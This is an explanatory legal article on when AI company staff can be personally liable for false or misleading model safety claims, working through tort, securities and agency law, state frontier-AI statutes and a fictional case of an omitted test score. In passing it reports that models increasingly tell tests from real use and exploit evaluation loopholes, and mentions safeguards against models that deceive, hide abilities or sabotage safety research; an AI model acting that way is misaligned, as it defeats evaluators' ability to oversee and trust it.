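# Personal liability of AI company staff for false claims about model safety

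## Safety claims, the people behind them and the basic kinds of liability

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about how dangerous those models are, how they tested them and what safeguards they put in place. These statements are safety claims, as are statements about whether a company followed its own safety rules. A safety claim that is false, or misleading because of what it leaves out, is a misrepresentation, and the company may be liable for it. Personal liability means that an individual is liable as well as, or instead of, the company. That person could be an engineer, one of the safety staff who test models and write up the results, an executive or a board member. Most of the law that decides this is much older than AI and comes from the rules on fraud, negligence, securities, consumer protection and the relationship between employers and workers.

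As far as news reports up to November 2026 show, no court has yet held an employee of a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) personally liable for a false safety claim. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argues that executives should face personal legal consequences when they knowingly put the public at risk. The title is fair about results so far but overstates the gap in the law, since rules that could make a person liable already exist and claimants have begun to invoke them. The disputes that have ended did not settle whether staff are personally liable for false safety claims. Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled the litigation against it, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam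 Altman, but that suit was about how the company had changed since its founding, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

### How a safety claim comes about

A safety claim usually starts with a test. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it solves. The count depends on the model but also on which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and how long it may work. It may also depend on whether the model can tell that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A low score therefore shows only that the model did not demonstrate an ability under the test conditions,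 but many readers will conclude that it lacks the ability.

Staff then summarize the logs and use the summary to draft the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Colleagues from legal, product and communications edit the draft, and a senior person approves it. This is a sketch, and the order surely differs from one developer to the next. Outsiders see little of this process. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes developers' testing and governance as highly opaque, with safety claims checked largely by the companies themselves or by evaluators under contract to them. A reader of the finished card cannot tell whether someone removed a number, or who did.

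Lawyers are pressing companies to keep better records of this process. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) advise having compliance, securities and communications staff jointly review every AI-related statement, and writing down the factual basis of each claim before making it. The advice is meant to protect the company, but these records would also show who saw which result and when, which is evidence a claimant needs to hold an individual liable.

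After a company publishes a safety claim, salespeople repeat it to customers, a policy team sends a version to a regulator, and the chief executive mentions it on a call with investors. They tend to drop its qualifications. Pao and colleagues give the example of a transparency report that describes an incident-reporting structure for one family of models. The chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting across all the systems that customers build on those models. The report is accurate, but the statement to investors may not be, even though the executive only slightly broadens what the report said.

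The main documents and their readers are these:

| Document | Main readers | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, regulators | How the developer tests models, and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold |
| System card or transparency report | Customers, researchers, the public | Test results, known risks and safeguards for one model |
| Confidential risk summary | Regulators | The developer's assessment of catastrophic risks |
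| Incident report | Regulators | What went wrong and how serious it was |
| Website and advertising | Customers | Short, general assurances |
| Securities filing, earnings call, investor deck | Investors | Risks to the business and how the company controls them |
| Internal risk report or board summary | Executives and directors | A condensed account of test results and staff concerns |

Many of these began as voluntary documents. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They add that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to write them into law. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, and California's SB 53 are examples.

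Because the documents have different readers, one can contradict another for a long time before anyone compares them. This happened at Cruise, the driverless-car subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. The full account reached the public only after California's motor-vehicle department suspended the company's permit. Investors sued General Motors, Cruise and several executives that December. In March 2025, as Pao and colleagues recount, the court compared the public statements with the regulatory record and found that they differed enough for the investors to plead both falsity and a culpable state of mind. The ruling allowed key claims to go ahead, but the investors still had to prove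 them.

### A running example

The following company and its staff are fictional. They serve to try out each legal test on the same facts.

An AI developer has a safety framework under which a model counts as dangerous if it solves at least 10 of 40 cyberattack tasks. In a first test, its new model solves 6. The evaluator then repeats the test with better software tools for running commands and recovering from mistakes, and the model solves 14. The published system card reports that the model solved 6 of the 40 tasks, below the threshold of 10, and does not mention the second test.

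Five people had a part in this:

- The evaluator ran both tests and passed on both results.
- The safety lead drafted the system card, with both results in it.
- The editor cut the second result from the draft.
- The chief executive approved the card and later repeated its claim to investors.
- A director, who sits on the company's board, saw a summary.

Every word the company published about the first test is true. The company can also point out that its framework does not specify which tools the model should have, and that the first test was the usual one. But real attackers would use the best tools they could get, so the second test looks like the better guide to the danger. The example leaves open why the editor made the cut, whether the chief executive ever saw the number 14, and what the director's summary contained. Several of the legal tests depend on these facts.

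### Civil, regulatory and criminal liability

If a bank bought the model relying on the card and suffered a loss, it could sue for compensation. In an American court, it would normally have to show that its version of events is more likely than not to be true. Private claimants have started to sue individuals as well as companies. In October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their daughter into giving up her epilepsy medication before a fatal seizure. The allegations remain unproven (International Business Times, *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, 2026). They concern the chatbot's advice more than anything OpenAI published about its safety.

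Regulatory liability arises when a public authority acts, typically to obtain a penalty or change how the company behaves. The authority may not need to find anyone who lost money. The terms can be confusing because American authorities often bring these cases in ordinary civil courts and call the fines civil penalties. Texas brought such a case on 23 October 2026, suing OpenAI and Altman under its deceptive-trade-practices law for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation and an order that would, among other things, require a court-appointed expert to approve new models. She calls the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. California's suit of 16 November appears to follow the more common course of naming only the company.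 It accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the L.A. Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions no individual defendant.

Criminal liability requires a prosecutor and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It is the only kind that can lead to prison, a penalty that can apply to individuals but not to companies. The same conduct can lead to more than one kind of proceeding at once. For example, Florida was already conducting a separate criminal investigation when it sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

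### The ladder of mental states

The state of mind that a claimant or prosecutor has to prove varies from rule to rule. The possible states form a scale, and the editor in the running example could have made the same cut in any of them.

Strict liability is the lowest standard, and the editor's state of mind does not matter under it. If such a rule applied to him, producing a misleading card would be enough to make him liable.

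Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. Suppose the editor thought the second test duplicated the first and deleted it to save space, without asking anyone. He meant no harm, but a careful editor would have checked before removing a result from a safety document. Showing that other developers do the same would not by itself clear him. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. This was common practice, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary standards, such as the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal force through negligence law. That is probably too strong if it means that the standards are binding by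 themselves, but a court may well treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

A person is reckless if they see a risk and take it anyway. The editor is reckless if he notices that 14 is above the threshold, realises that customers may draw the wrong conclusion without it, and cuts it because the card is due that afternoon. Some courts also call conduct reckless when the danger was so obvious that the person must have seen it. If the editor is certain that readers will take 6 to be the full result, he has knowledge. The law also treats a person as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, which is called wilful blindness. A chief executive who has heard that a second test went badly and tells her staff not to send her the figures could be found wilfully blind.

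Intent is the top rung. Here the editor removes the result so that customers will believe the model is below the threshold.

Fraud requires what American lawyers call scienter, which covers intent to deceive, knowledge of falsity and, in many courts, recklessness. Proof of a more culpable state of mind normally satisfies a rule that requires only a less culpable one. The more culpable states tend to carry more severe consequences, but evidence of them is harder to find. A deleted line in a draft shows that somebody cut a number but not what that person was thinking, so a claimant will look for evidence of that in messages, meeting notes and earlier drafts.

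### Why the company does not shield its staff

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they invested in it. If the developer in the example goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot ordinarily take a shareholder's house. People who work for a company sometimes assume that the same rule covers them, and for contracts they are roughly right. Keatinge (2015) explains in *The Liability of Managers and Other Agents for Their Own Actions* that an agent, someone who acts for another and under the other's control, does not become a party to a contract merely by negotiating or performing it for a company whose identity the other side knows. If the developer promised the bank a model below the threshold, the bank can sue only the developer for breaking that promise.

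The rule is different for torts, which are civil wrongs other than breaches of contract and include fraud and negligence. Under section 7.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, an agent is liable to a third party harmed by the agent's own tort, even if the agent was acting for somebody else or the employer is liable too. Keatinge gives the example of a manager who drives carelessly on company business and hits someone. The manager is liable, as any other driver would be. Georgia Code's *Individual Liability of Agent by Undertaking, When Exceeding Authority, and for Tort* (2020) contains a provision, first enacted in 1863, that makes an agent responsible for his own tortious act "whether acting by command of his principal or not".

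Orders from above are therefore a poor defence. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) limits the duty to obey to lawful instructions, so an editor who refuses to falsify a card breaks no duty to his employer under that rule. If he complies and the falsification is a tort, he remains liable to the outsider. The order does affect who ultimately pays. According to a Saylor Academy textbook, an agent must reimburse the employer for damages it paid on his account if he acted wrongfully without authorisation, but not if the employer directed the wrong.

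Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) states that an agent is always liable for the agent's own torts. The harder question is whether the agent committed a tort against this particular claimant. According to Keatinge, section 7.02 of the Restatement requires that the agent breached a duty owed directly to the third party, and a duty to the employer is not enough. If the evaluator in the example had instead run the second test carelessly and got a wrong number, she would have failed her employer, but it is doubtful that she also owed a duty of care to a bank she had never heard of. It is more doubtful still because the bank lost money and nobody was physically injured, a distinction Keatinge lists among the relevant factors. A deliberate lie is different because the duty not to defraud the people one sets out to deceive does not depend on any prior relationship with them.

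Vicarious liability makes the company liable too, because an employer is liable for torts that its employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was not at fault. Section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's text includes in that scope assigned work and any course of conduct under the employer's control. An act falls outside it only when it is part of an independent course of conduct by which the employee does not mean to serve the employer at all. The editor's cut is clearly within that scope if he was editing the card as part of his job, even if nobody asked for the cut. The bank could sue the editor, the company or both, but it could not collect the same loss twice. In practice it would sue the company, which has the money and probably the insurance.

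This added liability falls on the employer, and a manager is not the employer of the people who report to her. Likewise, under the Georgia Code, an agent is not responsible for the negligence of an "underservant" whom he employs on his principal's behalf. The chief executive in the example is therefore not liable for the editor's cut simply because the editor works under her. To hold her liable, a claimant has to point to her own conduct, such as her approval of the card, her statements to investors or a failure to act when she had a duty to.

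## When a safety claim is a misrepresentation

To hold anyone liable for a misrepresentation, a claimant must first show that there was one, and much depends on the kind of statement the company published. "The model solved 6 of 40 tasks" is a statement of fact, which anyone with access to the logs could check. "We believe the model is safe to release" is an opinion, and "we will retest it every month" is a promise. "We care deeply about safety" is sales talk, or puffery, which is too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A half-truth is accurate but misleads because of what it leaves out. Saying nothing about a subject is usually lawful unless a rule requires disclosure.

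### Half-truths and silence

The U.S. Supreme Court drew the line between a half-truth and silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil with a sulphur content of around 3%. A United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ship fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Rule 10b-5(b) forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's statements from misleading readers.

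Moab argued that a separate SEC regulation required Macquarie to disclose the sulphur cap, and the appeals court thought a breach of that regulation was enough. A unanimous Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an investor who sues under Rule 10b-5(b) has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who does not tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them a half-truth by saying he had dessert.

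Under the Supreme Court's ruling in Macquarie v. Moab, a developer that publishes no cyberattack results is not liable for its silence under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's securities fraud rule, but one that publishes only the more reassuring of two results may be liable for a half-truth. This gives developers a reason to publish less. The ruling is narrow, though. As the Court pointed out, the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act also makes a company liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document it files before selling securities to the public. The justices did not decide exactly when a statement misleads as a half-truth, or whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure silence. And if a statute requires a developer to publish a safety report, publishing nothing can violate that statute without being fraud.

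### How an opinion can mislead

Safety claims contain a lot of judgement, so the rules on opinions matter a great deal. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued over the statement. The Court held that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Saying "I think the coffee is hot", rather than "the coffee is hot", admits the possibility of error.

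An opinion can still mislead in three ways. The speaker may not hold it. Justice Kagan's example is a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market when she knows they came second. The opinion may also contain a false supporting fact, as it would if she added that the company uses a patented technology and it does not. Or the speaker may fail to disclose that she had less basis for the opinion than a reasonable reader would assume. A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, may mislead investors even if its managers believe the statement.

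A claimant who argues that a company lacked a basis for its opinion must identify particular facts about what the company knew or did or didn't investigate, not just complain that it failed to explain its reasons. Readers also have to take into account the hedges and disclaimers around a statement. A company doesn't have to report every dissent. If one junior lawyer doubted a practice and six senior colleagues approved it, leaving out the doubt would not make the opinion misleading. That example needs some care when applied to an AI developer, because the junior evaluator may be the only person who has read the logs, and the six people who overruled her may have seen only a brief summary.

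Omnicare concerned section 11, which makes a company liable even for innocent misstatements in a registration statement. A system card is not a registration statement, but the Court noted that similar principles apply in the ordinary law of misrepresentation. There too, a listener may take an opinion to mean that the speaker knows facts that justify it, especially if the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. AI developers usually have such knowledge, since outsiders see little of their testing.

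### Three typical sentences

The phrase "built with safety in mind" is probably puffery, since Pao and colleagues observe that courts often treat general statements about safety that way. They explain that the court in the Cruise litigation did not let investors sue over the phrase "fully driverless", because reasonable investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. But the court allowed claims over "Level 4" autonomy, a term that an engineering standard defines. A developer that calls a model "low risk" in an advertisement is therefore less exposed to liability than one that uses the same words as a category in its published framework. Specific detail also increases exposure. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over a security statement on its website that listed specific practices.

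"We found no evidence of dangerous capabilities" is a statement of fact about what a company found. It is literally true even if the company ran no tests, but most readers would assume that it had tested properly, so without serious testing the statement is a half-truth. If a test did produce such evidence and the company discounted it, the statement is false. The company may have had good reasons to discount the evidence, but it should then have written that it found no convincing evidence and explained why.

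"The model is below our threshold" is a statement of fact if the framework sets a number and fixes the test conditions. If the framework leaves the decision to expert judgement, the statement is an opinion worded as a fact. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, leaving out "we believe" increases the legal risk, because the company then claims certainty about something it only estimated. Adding those words does not protect a company that ignored its own contrary results.

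### Fraud and negligent misrepresentation

A fraud claimant generally has to prove that the defendant misrepresented a material fact with scienter and meant others to act on it, and that the claimant relied on the misrepresentation and suffered a loss as a result. Half-truths count as misrepresentations. California's Civil Code, as cited in the California Supreme Court's *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997), treats it as deceit to suppress a material fact while giving misleading information about other facts. If the bank in the running example bought the model on price alone without opening the system card, its fraud claim would ordinarily fail even if every number in the card were invented.

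A speaker can be liable for negligent misrepresentation without being dishonest, if they took too little care in checking or communicating the information. Because this standard is easier to meet, courts limit more strictly who can sue when the only loss is money. The rule is broader where a careless statement leads to physical harm. Under Section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another influential summary of American case law, people who negligently give false information are liable for physical harm that results when somebody reasonably acts on it. This includes harm to that person and to others whom they should have expected to be put in danger. Section 310 applies a similar rule to knowing falsehoods. It also covers people who know that they lack the knowledge they profess, which would fit an executive who announces that her company has ruled out a danger when she knows that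 nobody has tested for it.

Randi W. shows how far these rules reach. Officials at three California school districts allegedly wrote warm letters of recommendation for a former colleague while knowing of complaints that he had behaved sexually towards students. One official wrote that he "wouldn't hesitate" to recommend him for any position. Another district hired the man as a vice principal, and a 13-year-old student there alleged that he molested her. She sued both the districts and the officials who wrote the letters. The defendants answered that they had never denied the complaints, and that nobody expects a reference letter to tell the whole truth.

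The California Supreme Court ruled that the letters, if the allegations were true, were misleading half-truths that could support claims for both fraud and negligent misrepresentation. The student had presumably never seen the letters, but it was enough that the district that hired the man had relied on them. The court held that letter writers owe this duty to third persons only in cases involving physical injury or a special relationship. It noted that the writers could have avoided liability by disclosing everything or by confirming only the dates of employment. It assumed that ordinary business insurance would cover the negligence claim but not the fraud claim, which matters a good deal to an individual defendant. The ruling came before any trial, so it settled only that the student could pursue these claims.

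A similar claim against an AI developer's staff would need a chain of events like this one. A company that resells access to a model reads the model's system card, concludes that it need not screen its customers for hackers, and sells access to a criminal. The criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient is injured. The patient has never heard of the system card, but the reseller relied on it. The criminal's act would not automatically break the chain of causation, since the harm in Randi W. also came from a third person's alleged crime. It is uncertain whether courts would extend a rule about reference letters this far. The patient would have to show that the people who prepared the card should have foreseen this kind of injury, which is easier if the card discusses attacks on hospitals. The defence that nobody expects the whole truth would be weaker than it was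 for the letters, because the purpose of a system card is to report a model's risks.

### OpenAI's compute pledge

A promise is a misrepresentation if the person making it does not intend to keep it, because a promise implies a present intention. California law lists such a promise as a form of deceit. The same reasoning applies to an opinion that the speaker does not hold. Breaking a promise is not by itself a misrepresentation, because plans can change after the promise is made.

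OpenAI made a promise of this kind on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Compute is processing power, in practice time on specialised chips. Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work said that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that the company's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*). OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

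Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, puts the actual share at 1–2%, citing a New Yorker investigation. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the state makes the same allegation and adds that the researchers worked on older and weaker chips. Meyer, a former chief technologist of the US consumer-finance regulator, argues that the pledge was material, apparently false and made while OpenAI was raising money from investors. She also reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said the pledged 20% had "never been realistic".

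Murati's remark is probably the best evidence for Meyer's view, but its weight depends largely on when she formed that opinion. If she held it in July 2023 and told the people who approved the announcement, it suggests they did not mean the promise or had no basis for it. If she reached it later, her remark shows only that the company planned badly. The refusals to provide chips are even weaker evidence, because a company can make a promise sincerely and abandon it six months later when chips run short.

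Even the breach is harder to establish than the two percentages suggest. The 20% refers to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whereas Meyer describes the 1–2% as a share of the company's compute, without giving a date. If the total had grown tenfold in the meantime, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total. Anyone who dates the pledge to 2022 is therefore using the wrong baseline. Kahn's sources mostly avoid this problem because they compared the team's share with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But one of them said that nobody had defined how to spread the 20% over the four years. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI would have until July 2027. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it might try to count work done elsewhere in the company.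 It would find either argument difficult after disbanding the team, but the pledge's vague wording leaves room for both.

A private claimant would also have to show reliance and loss. Investors did not obviously lose money, because the company could presumably use the chips the safety team did not get for products that earn money. A researcher who turned down another job to join the team would have a better claim, since the announcement was partly a recruitment notice.

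The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls reckless and wilful conduct. But the count for fraudulent misrepresentation is against OpenAI, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The managers who later refused the team's requests for chips may have caused the company to break its promise, but unlike approving the announcement, their refusal was not a statement to anyone outside the company.

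### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

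OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. It based this conclusion on proxy tests, which measure something thought to go along with autonomy, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

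Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

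Breaking a framework is a separate wrong from misrepresenting compliance with it, and a company that openly announced it was ignoring its own rule would commit only the first. OpenAI's claim to have complied may be true if its reading of the rule is correct. Even if the Midas Project's reading is correct and the claim is wrong, it may still have been an honest opinion about an unclear text. A claimant would therefore look for evidence of how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before they knew how the model had scored. Messages from 2025 in which staff assumed the safeguards applied to every high-risk model would damage OpenAI more than an argument about grammar. The clarification could be correct even though publishing it with the model that needed it looks convenient.

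Uncertain tests also make a misrepresentation harder to prove. The statement that a model "did not demonstrate" an ability is true whenever the model failed the tests, even if the tests were poor. The experts' conclusion is an opinion, and OpenAI disclosed that it rested on proxy tests, so a careful reader knew of that weakness. A claimant would need to show a fact that readers did not know, such as that most of the advisory group thought the proxy tests uninformative.

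Chance makes it harder to prove a claim false, even when the threshold is a number. Suppose a model has a one-in-four chance of solving each of 40 tasks, independently of the others. On average it will solve 10, which is the threshold in the running example, but in about 44% of runs it will solve 9 or fewer. A developer that runs the test once, gets a score of 9 and reports it as below the threshold has told the truth. A critic who repeats the test and gets 11 has not proved the report false. The report could be misleading, however, if the developer had run the test five times and published only the lowest score.

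### The running example

The published card is literally true, because the model solved 6 of the 40 tasks in the first test and the threshold is 10. It is still misleading if a reasonable reader would conclude that the developer had no result above the threshold. Most readers probably would, since developers compare a score with a threshold to show whether the model crossed it. The omitted score of 14 also seems clearly material, because it is above the company's own threshold. The company's best answer, that the first test was the usual one, would be more convincing if the card had described the tools.

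Slightly different wording would have made the card worse. "We found no evidence that the model reaches our threshold" would be false, since a score of 14 is evidence, even if the company thinks it weak. "The model is below our threshold" would probably be false too, because the framework does not limit the tools and the model solved more than 10 tasks with better ones. Adding "we believe" would make it an opinion that somebody at the company may honestly have held, but it would mislead by omitting a direct test result against it, which is much stronger than one junior colleague's doubt. If the company had published nothing about cyberattacks, an investor would have no half-truth to sue over under Rule 10b-5(b).

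The chief executive's wording to investors therefore matters as much as the card's. If she repeated the score of 6 exactly, she repeated a half-truth. If she shortened it to "our model is below the danger threshold", she probably said something false, although without scienter it would not be fraud. The safety lead's draft included both results and was not misleading. The card became misleading when the editor cut one of them, even though he wrote nothing false.

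## What frontier AI laws demand of companies and of individuals

Fraud and securities law apply to every kind of business, but since 2025 several American states have also passed laws specifically for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois forbid these companies to make false or misleading statements about the worst dangers of their models. Connecticut has no such ban, but it requires large developers to show employees' warnings to their officers and directors. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fine companies that give misleading answers to its questions about a model. All these AI laws impose both the duties and the penalties on the company.

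| Law | Who owes the duty | What it forbids or requires | State of mind | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers; only large ones for claims about frameworks | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | No proof of intent needed, but an exception for honest and reasonable statements | Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
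| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | As in California | Attorney General | As in New York |
| Connecticut S.B. 5, section 2, in force since October 2026 | Frontier developers; only large ones for sharing reports | Employees' danger reports must reach officers and directors; no ban on false statements | None specified | Attorney General | $1,000 per violation |
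| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101, with fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | No incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | Intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 bans two kinds of misleading statement, and AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces both bans in full. The first forbids every frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, must also not mislead anyone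 about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would therefore not normally break the ban on misstating catastrophic risk. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

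The developer in the running example might argue that its 40 cyberattack tasks measure how much the model helps human hackers, while the definition of catastrophic risk covers only attacks a model carries out without meaningful oversight. The ban on misstating compliance would probably still apply. A framework is by definition a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, so a company that puts a cyberattack threshold in one can hardly claim that the threshold is unrelated to those risks. The system card also compares the score with that threshold, which amounts to a statement about how the company applied its framework.

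Neither ban mentions knowledge or intent, but there is an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so the exception does not protect an honest but careless one. This brings the standard close to negligence, well below the scienter that fraud requires. If the editor cut the second result by honest mistake, a fraud claim against him would probably fail, but California could still pursue the company if a reasonable company would have checked. SB 53 does not specify who has to prove that the exception applies, or whose good faith counts when the editor, the safety lead and the chief executive each knew different things.

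The exception applies only to the bans on misleading statements. A large developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Failing to publish a compliant report is itself a violation, as is failing to follow the framework. In the running example, California's attorney general could argue that a card without the score of 14 does not properly summarize the results. He would not have to show that the card misled anyone, and the company could not rely on the exception. The company would reply that every summary leaves something out. That is true, but it is not very persuasive when the company left out the result above the threshold.

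A developer may redact information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally describe the kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original information for five years. The editor's undisclosed cut does not meet these conditions. If a company does meet them, the preserved version may later help a claimant find out what the company withheld.

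Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalty, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer can violate the ban on misstating catastrophic risk without being penalized under the law. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that repeats one misleading claim on its website and in a report might have committed one violation or two.

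Legislators weakened these provisions to win over opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 11 September 2025, lists the changes. Legislators added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The developer Anthropic supported the bill, while industry groups including the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed and that at one stage included a perjury clause. The list of concessions includes no penalty for individuals, which suggests that the bargaining was over how much the company should pay and not whether its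 staff should be liable.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Before the amendment, the act forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under it, as the National Law Review summarized it. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops "knowingly" and extends the ban beyond those documents. It adopts both of California's bans and the same exception almost word for word.

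The change makes cases easier to bring. Under the earlier text, the state would have had to prove that the company knew its statement was false. Now a company that made a false statement escapes liability only if it was both honest and reasonable. The ban also covers more speech, since it could apply to a remark at a conference as well as an official report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the ban among the duties of all frontier developers, but again only large ones face the main penalties. The act does not allow private lawsuits over violations.

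A clause in the New York act preserves a large developer's right to argue, when a model causes a disaster, that another person, organisation or factor was responsible for the harm. The developer could blame a customer who misused the model, or perhaps one of its own employees. Blaming an employee would rarely help the company, because it would usually be vicariously liable for the employee's actions. The clause creates no new claim against the employee.

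Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same bans, exception and maximum penalties as New York's law. Large developers in Illinois will not have to publish a framework until January 2028. But the ban on misstating compliance with a framework has no separate starting date, so it seems to apply from January 2027 to any framework a large developer has already published, whether voluntarily or to comply with another state's law.

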